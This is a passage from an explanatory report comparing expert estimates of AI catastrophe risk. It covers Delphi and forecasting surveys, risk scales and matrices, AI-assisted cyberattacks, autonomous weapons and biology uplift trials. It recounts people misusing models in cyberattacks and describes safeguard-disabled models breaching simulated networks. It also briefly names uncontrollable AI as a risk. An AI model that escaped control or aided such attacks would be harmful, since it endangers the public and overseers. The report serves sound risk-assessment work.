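The same panel's answers to another question in the 2026 survey help show how much the definition matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, which is only approximate because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products. Lowering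 the threshold therefore raises this panel's near-term estimate about fiftyfold.

That doesn't close the gap completely. The Delphi panel's figure should be lower than the 15%, because it covers a single category with a threshold of a million, while the 15% covers AI-driven events of every kind and needs only 50 deaths. Yet the panel's figure is 21.5%. Different definitions could explain some of the remainder, because the Delphi rubric counts harm to democracy, rights and privacy, and lets damage accumulate instead of requiring one event. The rest probably comes from the choice of experts, since people who specialise in a danger usually consider it serious. The Delphi panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and each rated only the dangers in their own field.

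This is not a disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The institute's 0.3% also comes from experts, and at the lower threshold its superforecasters were the more pessimistic group, with a forecast of 70% by 2050.

The two projects also summarise their answers differently, with the Delphi study reporting the panel's mean and the institute reporting the median. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%. This choice matters when experts disagree widely, and the Delphi team says its experts "diverge sharply" over how much probability to give catastrophe.

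The answer format may have raised the figures further, because someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may leave a few in the last box out of caution. Even with mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. These included exposure to toxic content, which one expert wrote was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own within five years.

Different expectations about AI progress explain only some of the differences in risk estimates. The institute's median expert gives a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then. That is a large difference, and forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. But someone who was certain of the rapid scenario would only raise the panel's estimate from 0.3% to 1%.

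The Delphi team anticipated most of these objections. It replies that its more lenient definition makes comparison with the tournaments difficult, and that its results are within a factor of ten of a public forecast about a less extreme event. It accepts that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that volunteers may be unusually worried. It chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. It describes the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

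This is a fair defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the percentages. If all specialists exaggerate to a similar degree, the ranking can still be right even though every probability is too high. If specialists in some fields exaggerate more than others, the ranking is distorted too, and a study in which specialists rate only the risks in their own field can't detect that.

A reader who commented on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's summary of the study, raised a different doubt, asking whether the figures would change much if they covered every cause of catastrophe and not only AI. If they wouldn't, AI may be blamed for dangers that would exist without it, because people now use it in almost everything. The Delphi study has no figure for all causes, but the institute does. Its median expert attributes about two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid,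 and about 30% if it is slow. So this panel, at least, thinks AI adds to the danger. But some of its members gave AI a high share because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it, which is close to the reader's complaint.

### Six colours for the next hundred years

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, gave up on precise probabilities and used colours. They modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Each colour stands for a range of probabilities of human extinction over the next 100 years, and goes with a level of effort to prevent it:

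| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives, observation | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
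| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and far-reaching state controls | AI that people can't control |
| Purple | Imminent | A war economy devoted to survival | A larger Cuban missile crisis |

Most of the ranges span two orders of magnitude. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that estimates of such risks are rarely more precise than that, and that greater precision often would not change what people should do.

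The scale can also cover disasters that leave survivors. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a global catastrophe with more than a billion deaths has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance. They put the chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation at very roughly 10% this century. Multiplying by 10% gives a 1% chance of extinction, which is orange. They also put the chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity at 10%. Multiplying by 1% gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, which is on the border between yellow and orange, and they chose yellow.

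A risk can move up one colour if people need to act within about five years, even if the disaster itself would come much later. For example, extreme global warming might not arrive until the end of the century, but cutting emissions helps most if it starts now.

The drawback is that a reader can't tell why a risk has its colour. An orange risk might have a 1% chance of causing extinction, or a 0.05% chance and an urgent deadline. The borders between colours can also separate risks that need similar responses. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. But on their own scale, a 5% risk is orange and calls for a Manhattan Project, while a 25% risk is red and calls for rationing.

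AI's red rating is also less certain than the table suggests. They write that experts could agree to call AI red even though its probability is too uncertain to estimate, so the colour reflects concern more than measurement. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to the Delphi team, and that estimate would make AI orange.

### How much risk is tolerable

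A ranking puts risks in order without saying whether any of them is acceptable. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, start from the other end. They want regulators to set a maximum probability for each risk, and developers to show that their work stays below it. They offer these examples:

- 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, other major threats to national security, and widespread loss of control over AI
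- 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and for a widespread increase in discrimination
- 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock, and for an unprecedented concentration of power

Such a table implicitly ranks harms by severity, since a regulator would presumably accept a higher probability only for a smaller harm. On these figures, the acceptable probability of an economic shock is a hundred times that of a biological attack. Wasil and colleagues warn that the numbers are only illustrations and not a guide to which problems deserve priority.

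Other industries have limits of this kind. In the United States, reactor designers must show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.05% over five years. Eighteen of the Delphi study's risks reached the 10% line, which is 200 times higher, and the study's threshold for harm is far worse than a damaged core. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at that level intolerable.

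Engineers derive the reactor figure from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, while the AI figure is the opinion of a Delphi panel. But other estimates of the AI risk also exceed the limit of 1 in 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity, 0.3%, is 300 times the limit, and even the lowest tournament estimate, 0.01%, is ten times the limit. People who disagree about the size of the danger by a factor of a thousand or more could therefore agree that it is too high, if they accepted a similar limit.

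The limits don't specify a time period, which makes them hard to apply. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per year is a hundred times as dangerous over a century as 1 in 100,000 per century. The limits also apply to each developer separately, so ten developers who all just meet the limit would together create about ten times the risk of one.

Proving compliance would be harder. To show by testing alone that a failure has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance, with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Developers can't release a powerful model into the world 300,000 times. Wasil and colleagues would let them submit evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how it was built, and about the company's security and emergency plans. All of that could make a disaster less likely, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to show that the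 probability is below 1 in 100,000.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem starts before anyone estimates probabilities, because people must first think of an event, and there may be many possible AI disasters that no one has thought of. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Over many rounds, people would think of more of these disasters, and the underwriters could then price them.

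The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could reduce alarm as well as raise it, since a frightening idea can look much less likely once someone has to write down every step. The estimates would still depend on judgement, but about more specific events than "weapons and cyberattacks". The methods are at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists questions that are still open.

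### What is wrong with risk matrices

The most common way to combine severity and likelihood is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. Companies and governments use these grids to rank risks in many areas, including road building and terrorism.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found four faults:

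- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.
- **Errors.** A smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.
- **Bad guidance on spending.** The categories don't contain enough information to divide a budget well.
- **Ambiguity.** Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge for themselves what counts as "severe" or "likely".

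A small example shows the errors. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. A two-by-two matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A risk is rated low if both numbers are under 0.5, high if both are over, and medium otherwise. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low, and its size is 0.16. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium, so it ranks higher, even though its size is only 0.07.

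The matrix's errors get worse if severe harms tend to be rare. Among risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.8, as they do for both of these, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Tossing a coin would rank these risks better than the matrix does, which is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks often follow this pattern, since small frauds are frequent and disasters are improbable.

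Part of the risk matrix method is still usable. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), Eight to Late's explanation for project managers, gives Cox's minimum requirements for a matrix as three rules. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not turn a green risk red without passing through yellow. As far as a grid allows, risks of equal size should have the same colour. For a three-by-three or four-by-four grid, only one colouring obeys all three rules. The lowest row and the lowest column are green, the corner with the highest likelihood and severity is red (one cell in the smaller grid and four in the larger), and everything else is yellow.

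A matrix like this can reliably separate very large risks from very small ones, but it gives little information about the yellow ones in between, which may be most of the risks. It is also a poor tool for catastrophes, because everything in the lowest row of likelihood is green no matter how severe it is. If the four rows are equally wide, the lowest covers every probability under 25%, so a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which the Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance, would be a low priority.

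Wider bands at the top of each scale reduce this problem. Suppose each band of likelihood and severity covers values ten times as high as the band below. A risk that is one band more severe and one band less likely than another is then on the same diagonal and gets the same colour. Two risks in one cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm, but a risk that is two or more diagonals higher always has the greater expected harm. The Torino scale uses diagonals of this sort, and Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that Cox's criticism applies to it. This method also requires a severity scale in units such as deaths or dollars, and the Delphi rubric has no such units for democracy, rights and discrimination.

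A review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that rankings depended on arbitrary choices about how to number the levels. Mean severity has the same problem. If catastrophe counted as 10 instead of 5, Risk A would score 3.65 and Risk B 4.65, so they would no longer tie.

People keep using matrices because they are quick and anyone can read them. Supporters also argue that officials in a crisis will use a simple ranking but ignore a complicated one. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* considers this argument and still advises against relying mainly on such rankings, partly because they can hide that one threat is many times larger than the rest. Cox is a little more lenient and would allow cautious use of matrices if their makers explain the judgements behind them.

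To decide how to spend its money, a government needs to know how much the spending would reduce each risk, which even a perfect ranking by size would not show. Suppose one risk has an expected cost of $10 billion and another $1 billion, and $100 million would reduce the larger by 1% or the smaller by half. Spending it on the smaller risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, compared with $100 million for the larger. The Delphi study's questions covered how much pragmatic efforts in general would help, but not which measures would work or what they would cost.

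## Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computer networks, and armies already own weapons that can choose a target without human input. The experts' estimates for these two risks can therefore be compared with real events. The harm so far is well below the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, and people disagree mainly about how easily it could grow.

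### AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence from 2025 comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites such analyses as growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Two of the best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and then demanded money. In November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do, but it was poorly placed to measure the victims' losses.

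The clearest public case from 2026 is an attack on the European Commission. According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), the Commission detected it on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline. The attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, according to Alexander Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The Commission knew of no ransom demand. It later found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its learning website, as Kovacs reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (2026).

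A city-wide power cut is minor on the Delphi rubric, so ten days of trouble with one employer's staff services can hardly rate higher. The leak would be substantial if it affected more than 1,000 people, and severe only if more than a million.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI tools since September, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The tools search continuously and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier.

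NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack on record, took place in 2017 without the help of modern AI. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. That is the top of the Delphi rubric's severe level and a tenth of its $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. None of the AI-assisted attacks described here caused nearly as much damage.

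### The December 2026 test

The best models can do much more than attackers have so far done with them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the simulation, estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts.

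The institute then built harder networks. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Three OpenAI models tried it:

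| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

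The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public using the released version should not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because if AI attackers are as noisy as the NCSC has found, 15 hours would give a team plenty of time to notice one.

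Real networks can also be easier to break into than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. The AI Security Institute believes its own results support that rating. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by being able to carry out a new kind of attack or to break into many critical systems. Zero Energy is better evidence of the first ability because it is one simulated company, not many real power stations or hospitals.

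Harder tests still defeat these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those labelled Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. (It solved only 30% of the Medium challenges, so the labels are a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

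A ceiling like this may not last. The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Newer models have since exceeded the projections.

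### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI helps people find flaws in software faster than ever. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and cyber defence within months. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since then. Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public.

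That is only partly reassuring, because if the share stays the same while the number of known flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. A count of flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers may use one flaw once and another against thousands of companies. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reported that officials had not seen attacks rise in step with discoveries by early November. The NCSC's "marked rise" three weeks later was in AI-assisted attacks specifically, some of which may have replaced attacks people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

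The record number of software flaws being discovered is good news if defenders find them first and act on them. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, recently fixed more than a thousand in a month. But AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing fixes. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

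Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI systems to defend a network by themselves. Part of the difficulty is that mistakes hurt defenders more. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its own AI crashes a server, while an attacker whose AI crashes that server loses very little.

Software updates can also do damage, even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The more often companies have to rush out fixes, the more chances they have to make a mistake like this.

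### How well the rankings fit cyberattacks

Money is no longer much of an obstacle to a very large attack. At the median cost of $168, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. The attackers would still need a model as good as Astra but without its safeguards, and they would have to get past security teams, which the test left out. The damage would also have to last, because if power companies restored supply within a day, losses from even an attack on several countries might be far less than $100 billion.

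Few attackers have a reason to attempt a catastrophic cyberattack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Criminals want to be paid, and their victims couldn't pay in a ruined economy. States at war are more worrying, and so are attacks that spread further than intended, as NotPetya did.

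The published rankings agree that the risk from cyberattacks comes early. The Singapore delegates listed AI-assisted cybercrime as already happening in 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk puts cyberattacks in its near-term tier, and the World Economic Forum's experts rank cyber insecurity 6th over the next two years and 8th over the next ten. Events since 2023 support these placements for theft, extortion and disruptions lasting days.

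The evidence so far does little to confirm or refute the Delphi panel's estimate of a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. The test results make a severe attack more plausible than it was in 2023, but no AI-assisted attack has come near the threshold, and three years without one would be unsurprising even if the panel were right. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. That will be easier to check, but the forecast doesn't specify severity, so a failed attempt on a single water company might count.

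### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether autonomous weapons are "already in use" depends on the definition. UN guidance, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) summarises it, covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Weapons have had some of these abilities for a long time, and Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe a spectrum instead of a sharp line. The examples in this table are theirs:

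| What the weapon does by itself | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steers to a target after a person fires it | Homing torpedoes | In use since the Second World War |
| Fires at incoming missiles | Last-defence guns on warships | In use for years by dozens of countries |
| Looks for radars and attacks them | Israel's Harpy drone | Deployed |
| Finds and attacks people | Turkey's Kargu-2 drone in Libya | Reported by the UN in 2021 |

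Autonomous weapons could be said to be more than 80 years old if the first row counts, but if only the last row does, the evidence is limited to a handful of reports. The legal and moral argument is mostly about the last row because those weapons target people, who, unlike radars, can surrender.

Two common uses of AI fall outside the UN definition: software that suggests targets for a person to approve, and drones that steer themselves for the last stretch after a pilot picks the target. Both can still kill the wrong people, for example if the person approving targets has only seconds for each. Campaigners who say that this technology is on the battlefield often include AI that helps select targets, so they may mean more than weapons that act alone.

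A weapon that can engage targets without an operator may not have been used that way. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed systems with this ability, and Maas and colleagues write that the number has since grown substantially. But many such weapons have an autonomous mode that the operator can leave off. South Korea, for instance, briefly placed sentry guns with an optional autonomous mode on its border with North Korea.

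### Battlefield use and casualties

In the best-known case, a 2021 UN report suggested that Kargu-2 drones had attacked soldiers fleeing a battle in Libya fully autonomously. The report gave no number of people killed by drones acting alone. Israel used swarms of drones in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and strike targets, though drones in a swarm can coordinate their flight while a person decides whether to attack. Both sides in Ukraine have drones that could in principle operate alone, but Maas and colleagues found it difficult to establish whether either had used them that way in 2022.

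Ukrainian officials attribute most battlefield casualties in the war to drones. People piloted most of these drones, so although the casualties are evidence of what cheap drones can do, they can't be used to measure the harm autonomous drones have done. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from weapons that chose their own targets.

Such a count may never exist, because the wreckage of a drone seldom shows whether a person or a program made the final decision. Armies have reasons to deny using autonomous mode, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do. One Chinese company allegedly marketed an armed drone as having "full autonomy", which shows that it expected the idea to appeal to buyers but does not prove that the drone was autonomous.

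If the Libyan report is right and even one soldier died, the event would count as at least substantial on the Delphi rubric. A severe rating would require roughly a hundred deaths, and no documented attack by weapons acting alone has killed that many people.

### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

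At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. The "protocol" became an "instrument", and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. By half past three on the final morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", because Russia rejected the original word.

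An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

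The Swiss have a point, since the expert group at least has a text to write and a deadline. But a state that objected to the word "negotiate" can veto the result in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could do that without Russia and the United States, but a treaty without two of the largest military powers would do little to prevent the worst case.

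### Could swarms kill on a catastrophic scale?

A person can pilot only one or a few drones at a time, so an army attacking with 100,000 of them needs a great many pilots. Autonomy removes that limit, so the number of people a swarm could kill would depend mainly on how many drones someone can build and deliver.

Maas and colleagues report the researcher Anthony Aguirre's estimate of what a mass-casualty drone attack would cost. He assumes that a small armed drone costs $100 and that half of the drones succeed, each injuring or killing one person. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling the price to cover delivery gives $40 million, about as much as some estimates of the cost of one North Korean nuclear warhead. Aguirre argues that attackers could get such weapons more easily than nuclear ones and could scale up the attack by buying more.

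Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. On Aguirre's figures, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million. They doubt that anyone could manage this in the near term, for these reasons:

- **Production.** A 2019 estimate put worldwide purchases of military attack drones at only 2,000 over the next decade. People bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, so an attack on this scale might become possible if commercial factories switched to weapons.
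- **Size.** Factories could make tiny drones in much larger numbers, but these lack the power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance.
- **Delivery.** Somebody has to get the drones close enough to their victims, in several parts of the world.
- **Motive.** States that could afford such a swarm can already get weapons that are as destructive or more so. Swarms would probably supplement those weapons without replacing them.
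- **Secrecy.** A terrorist group would struggle to prepare an attack of this size without anyone noticing.

They also consider the reply that a state expecting war with an equal might build far more drones than anyone does today. The US Navy was already discussing defences against swarms of up to a million drones in 2020. Each drone could also carry a weapon that kills many people, but the supply of those weapons would then become the limit. Mass production could lower the price, although Turchin thinks it would have to fall below $1 per drone.

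The production argument has weakened the most over time. Ukraine's government reported that the country made more than two million drones in 2024, a thousand times the 2019 estimate of how many attack drones the whole world would buy in ten years. Most were small, short-range and piloted by people, so they are not the weapons Aguirre describes. But a middle-income country at war built them in one year, so it is hard to argue that manufacturing capacity is the main obstacle.

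Aguirre's success rate, however, looks optimistic, because people take cover and armies jam drones or shoot them down. At a 10% success rate, 100,000 casualties would take a million drones and $200 million, and a million casualties would take ten million drones. Delivery and motive also remain serious barriers. Maas and colleagues worry more about swarms that carry weapons of mass destruction and about a government using swarms against its own people, because these cases avoid some of these limits. Such a government would have no borders to cross and perhaps no air defences to defeat.

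Whether a drone swarm attack counts as catastrophic also depends on the threshold. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thinks swarms could match the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons. An attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would not be a global catastrophe by the definition Maas, Matteucci and Cooke use. It would be severe on the Delphi rubric, and its death toll would be 2,000 times California's threshold of 50 casualties.

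### How well the rankings fit autonomous weapons

Rankings place autonomous weapons later than cyberattacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk puts autonomous drones in its intermediate tier, and Turchin and Denkenberger list drone swarms among the dangers of narrow AI, dangers that need no further breakthrough. The Delphi study gives no separate figure for autonomous weapons.

The intermediate tier still seems about right for swarms that kill on a catastrophic scale, but the first harm had probably happened by 2021, earlier than that tier implies. According to Turchin, a swarm catastrophe would require that drones become extremely cheap, defences lag behind, armies adopt swarms as strategic weapons, and more advanced AI arrive late. Drones have become cheaper and far more numerous, though they still cost far more than $1 each. But AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes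 the last condition less likely to hold. If that continues, swarms may matter less as a separate danger than as one of the weapons available to whoever controls a much more capable AI.

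## Biological weapons and nuclear command and control

AI is not known to have made any biological attack possible, and no state has launched a nuclear weapon because of an AI system's mistake. Forecasters therefore have to work from indirect evidence for both risks, whereas for cyberattacks and drones they can start from real attacks and estimate how much worse such attacks could get.

Capability tests measure what a model can do in an exam or exercise, and trials with people measure whether they do better with the model than without it. Expert judgement covers the steps that nobody can safely test, and past near misses show how an existing system came close to failing. All of this evidence is open to argument. A model can do well in an exam and still be of little use to a beginner, and people can read a near miss as proof that the safeguards are weak or that they work. Biology has many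 tests and some trials because researchers can substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones. Nobody can run a trial of a real nuclear crisis, so the evidence on nuclear command and control is mostly history, simulations and argument.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. The researchers ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial. The tasks call for dual-use skills, which are useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon.

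Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the study, but the researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

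Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. There was also no significant difference on any of the other tasks.

This null result is weaker than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would have required about 900 participants.

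Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the best available estimate of the effect's size, and it implies that these models are unlikely to have tripled these people's chance of success.

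Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is a poor guide to what models can do now. Most of the models tested are about a year and a half old. They often got technical details wrong, which held people back. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology models already make fewer such errors. Beginners will probably also get better at asking for help. In the trial, heavier users did no better than light ones, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Later models are more likely to improve on the help these gave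 beginners than to fall short of it.

### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as having reached its lower threshold, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons. It did so because it couldn't rule out that they would significantly help people with basic training. The trial, which included Claude Opus 4, couldn't rule this out either.

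Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that as a precaution the company treats its models as passing it. The finding that the model "has reached the threshold" therefore means that Anthropic protects it as if it had.

It has become harder to judge whether models cross the higher threshold, which covers help with new weapons. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

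The main evidence came from experts who tried Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would notice.

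The panels are so small that one chemist being more sceptical or more impressed could change the result. Exam results are more precise but harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, against an average of 0.22 for human experts, but this doesn't mean it is more than twice as good as a virologist. Anthropic plans to retire one of its other automated tests because it doubts that a good score reflects what would work in reality.

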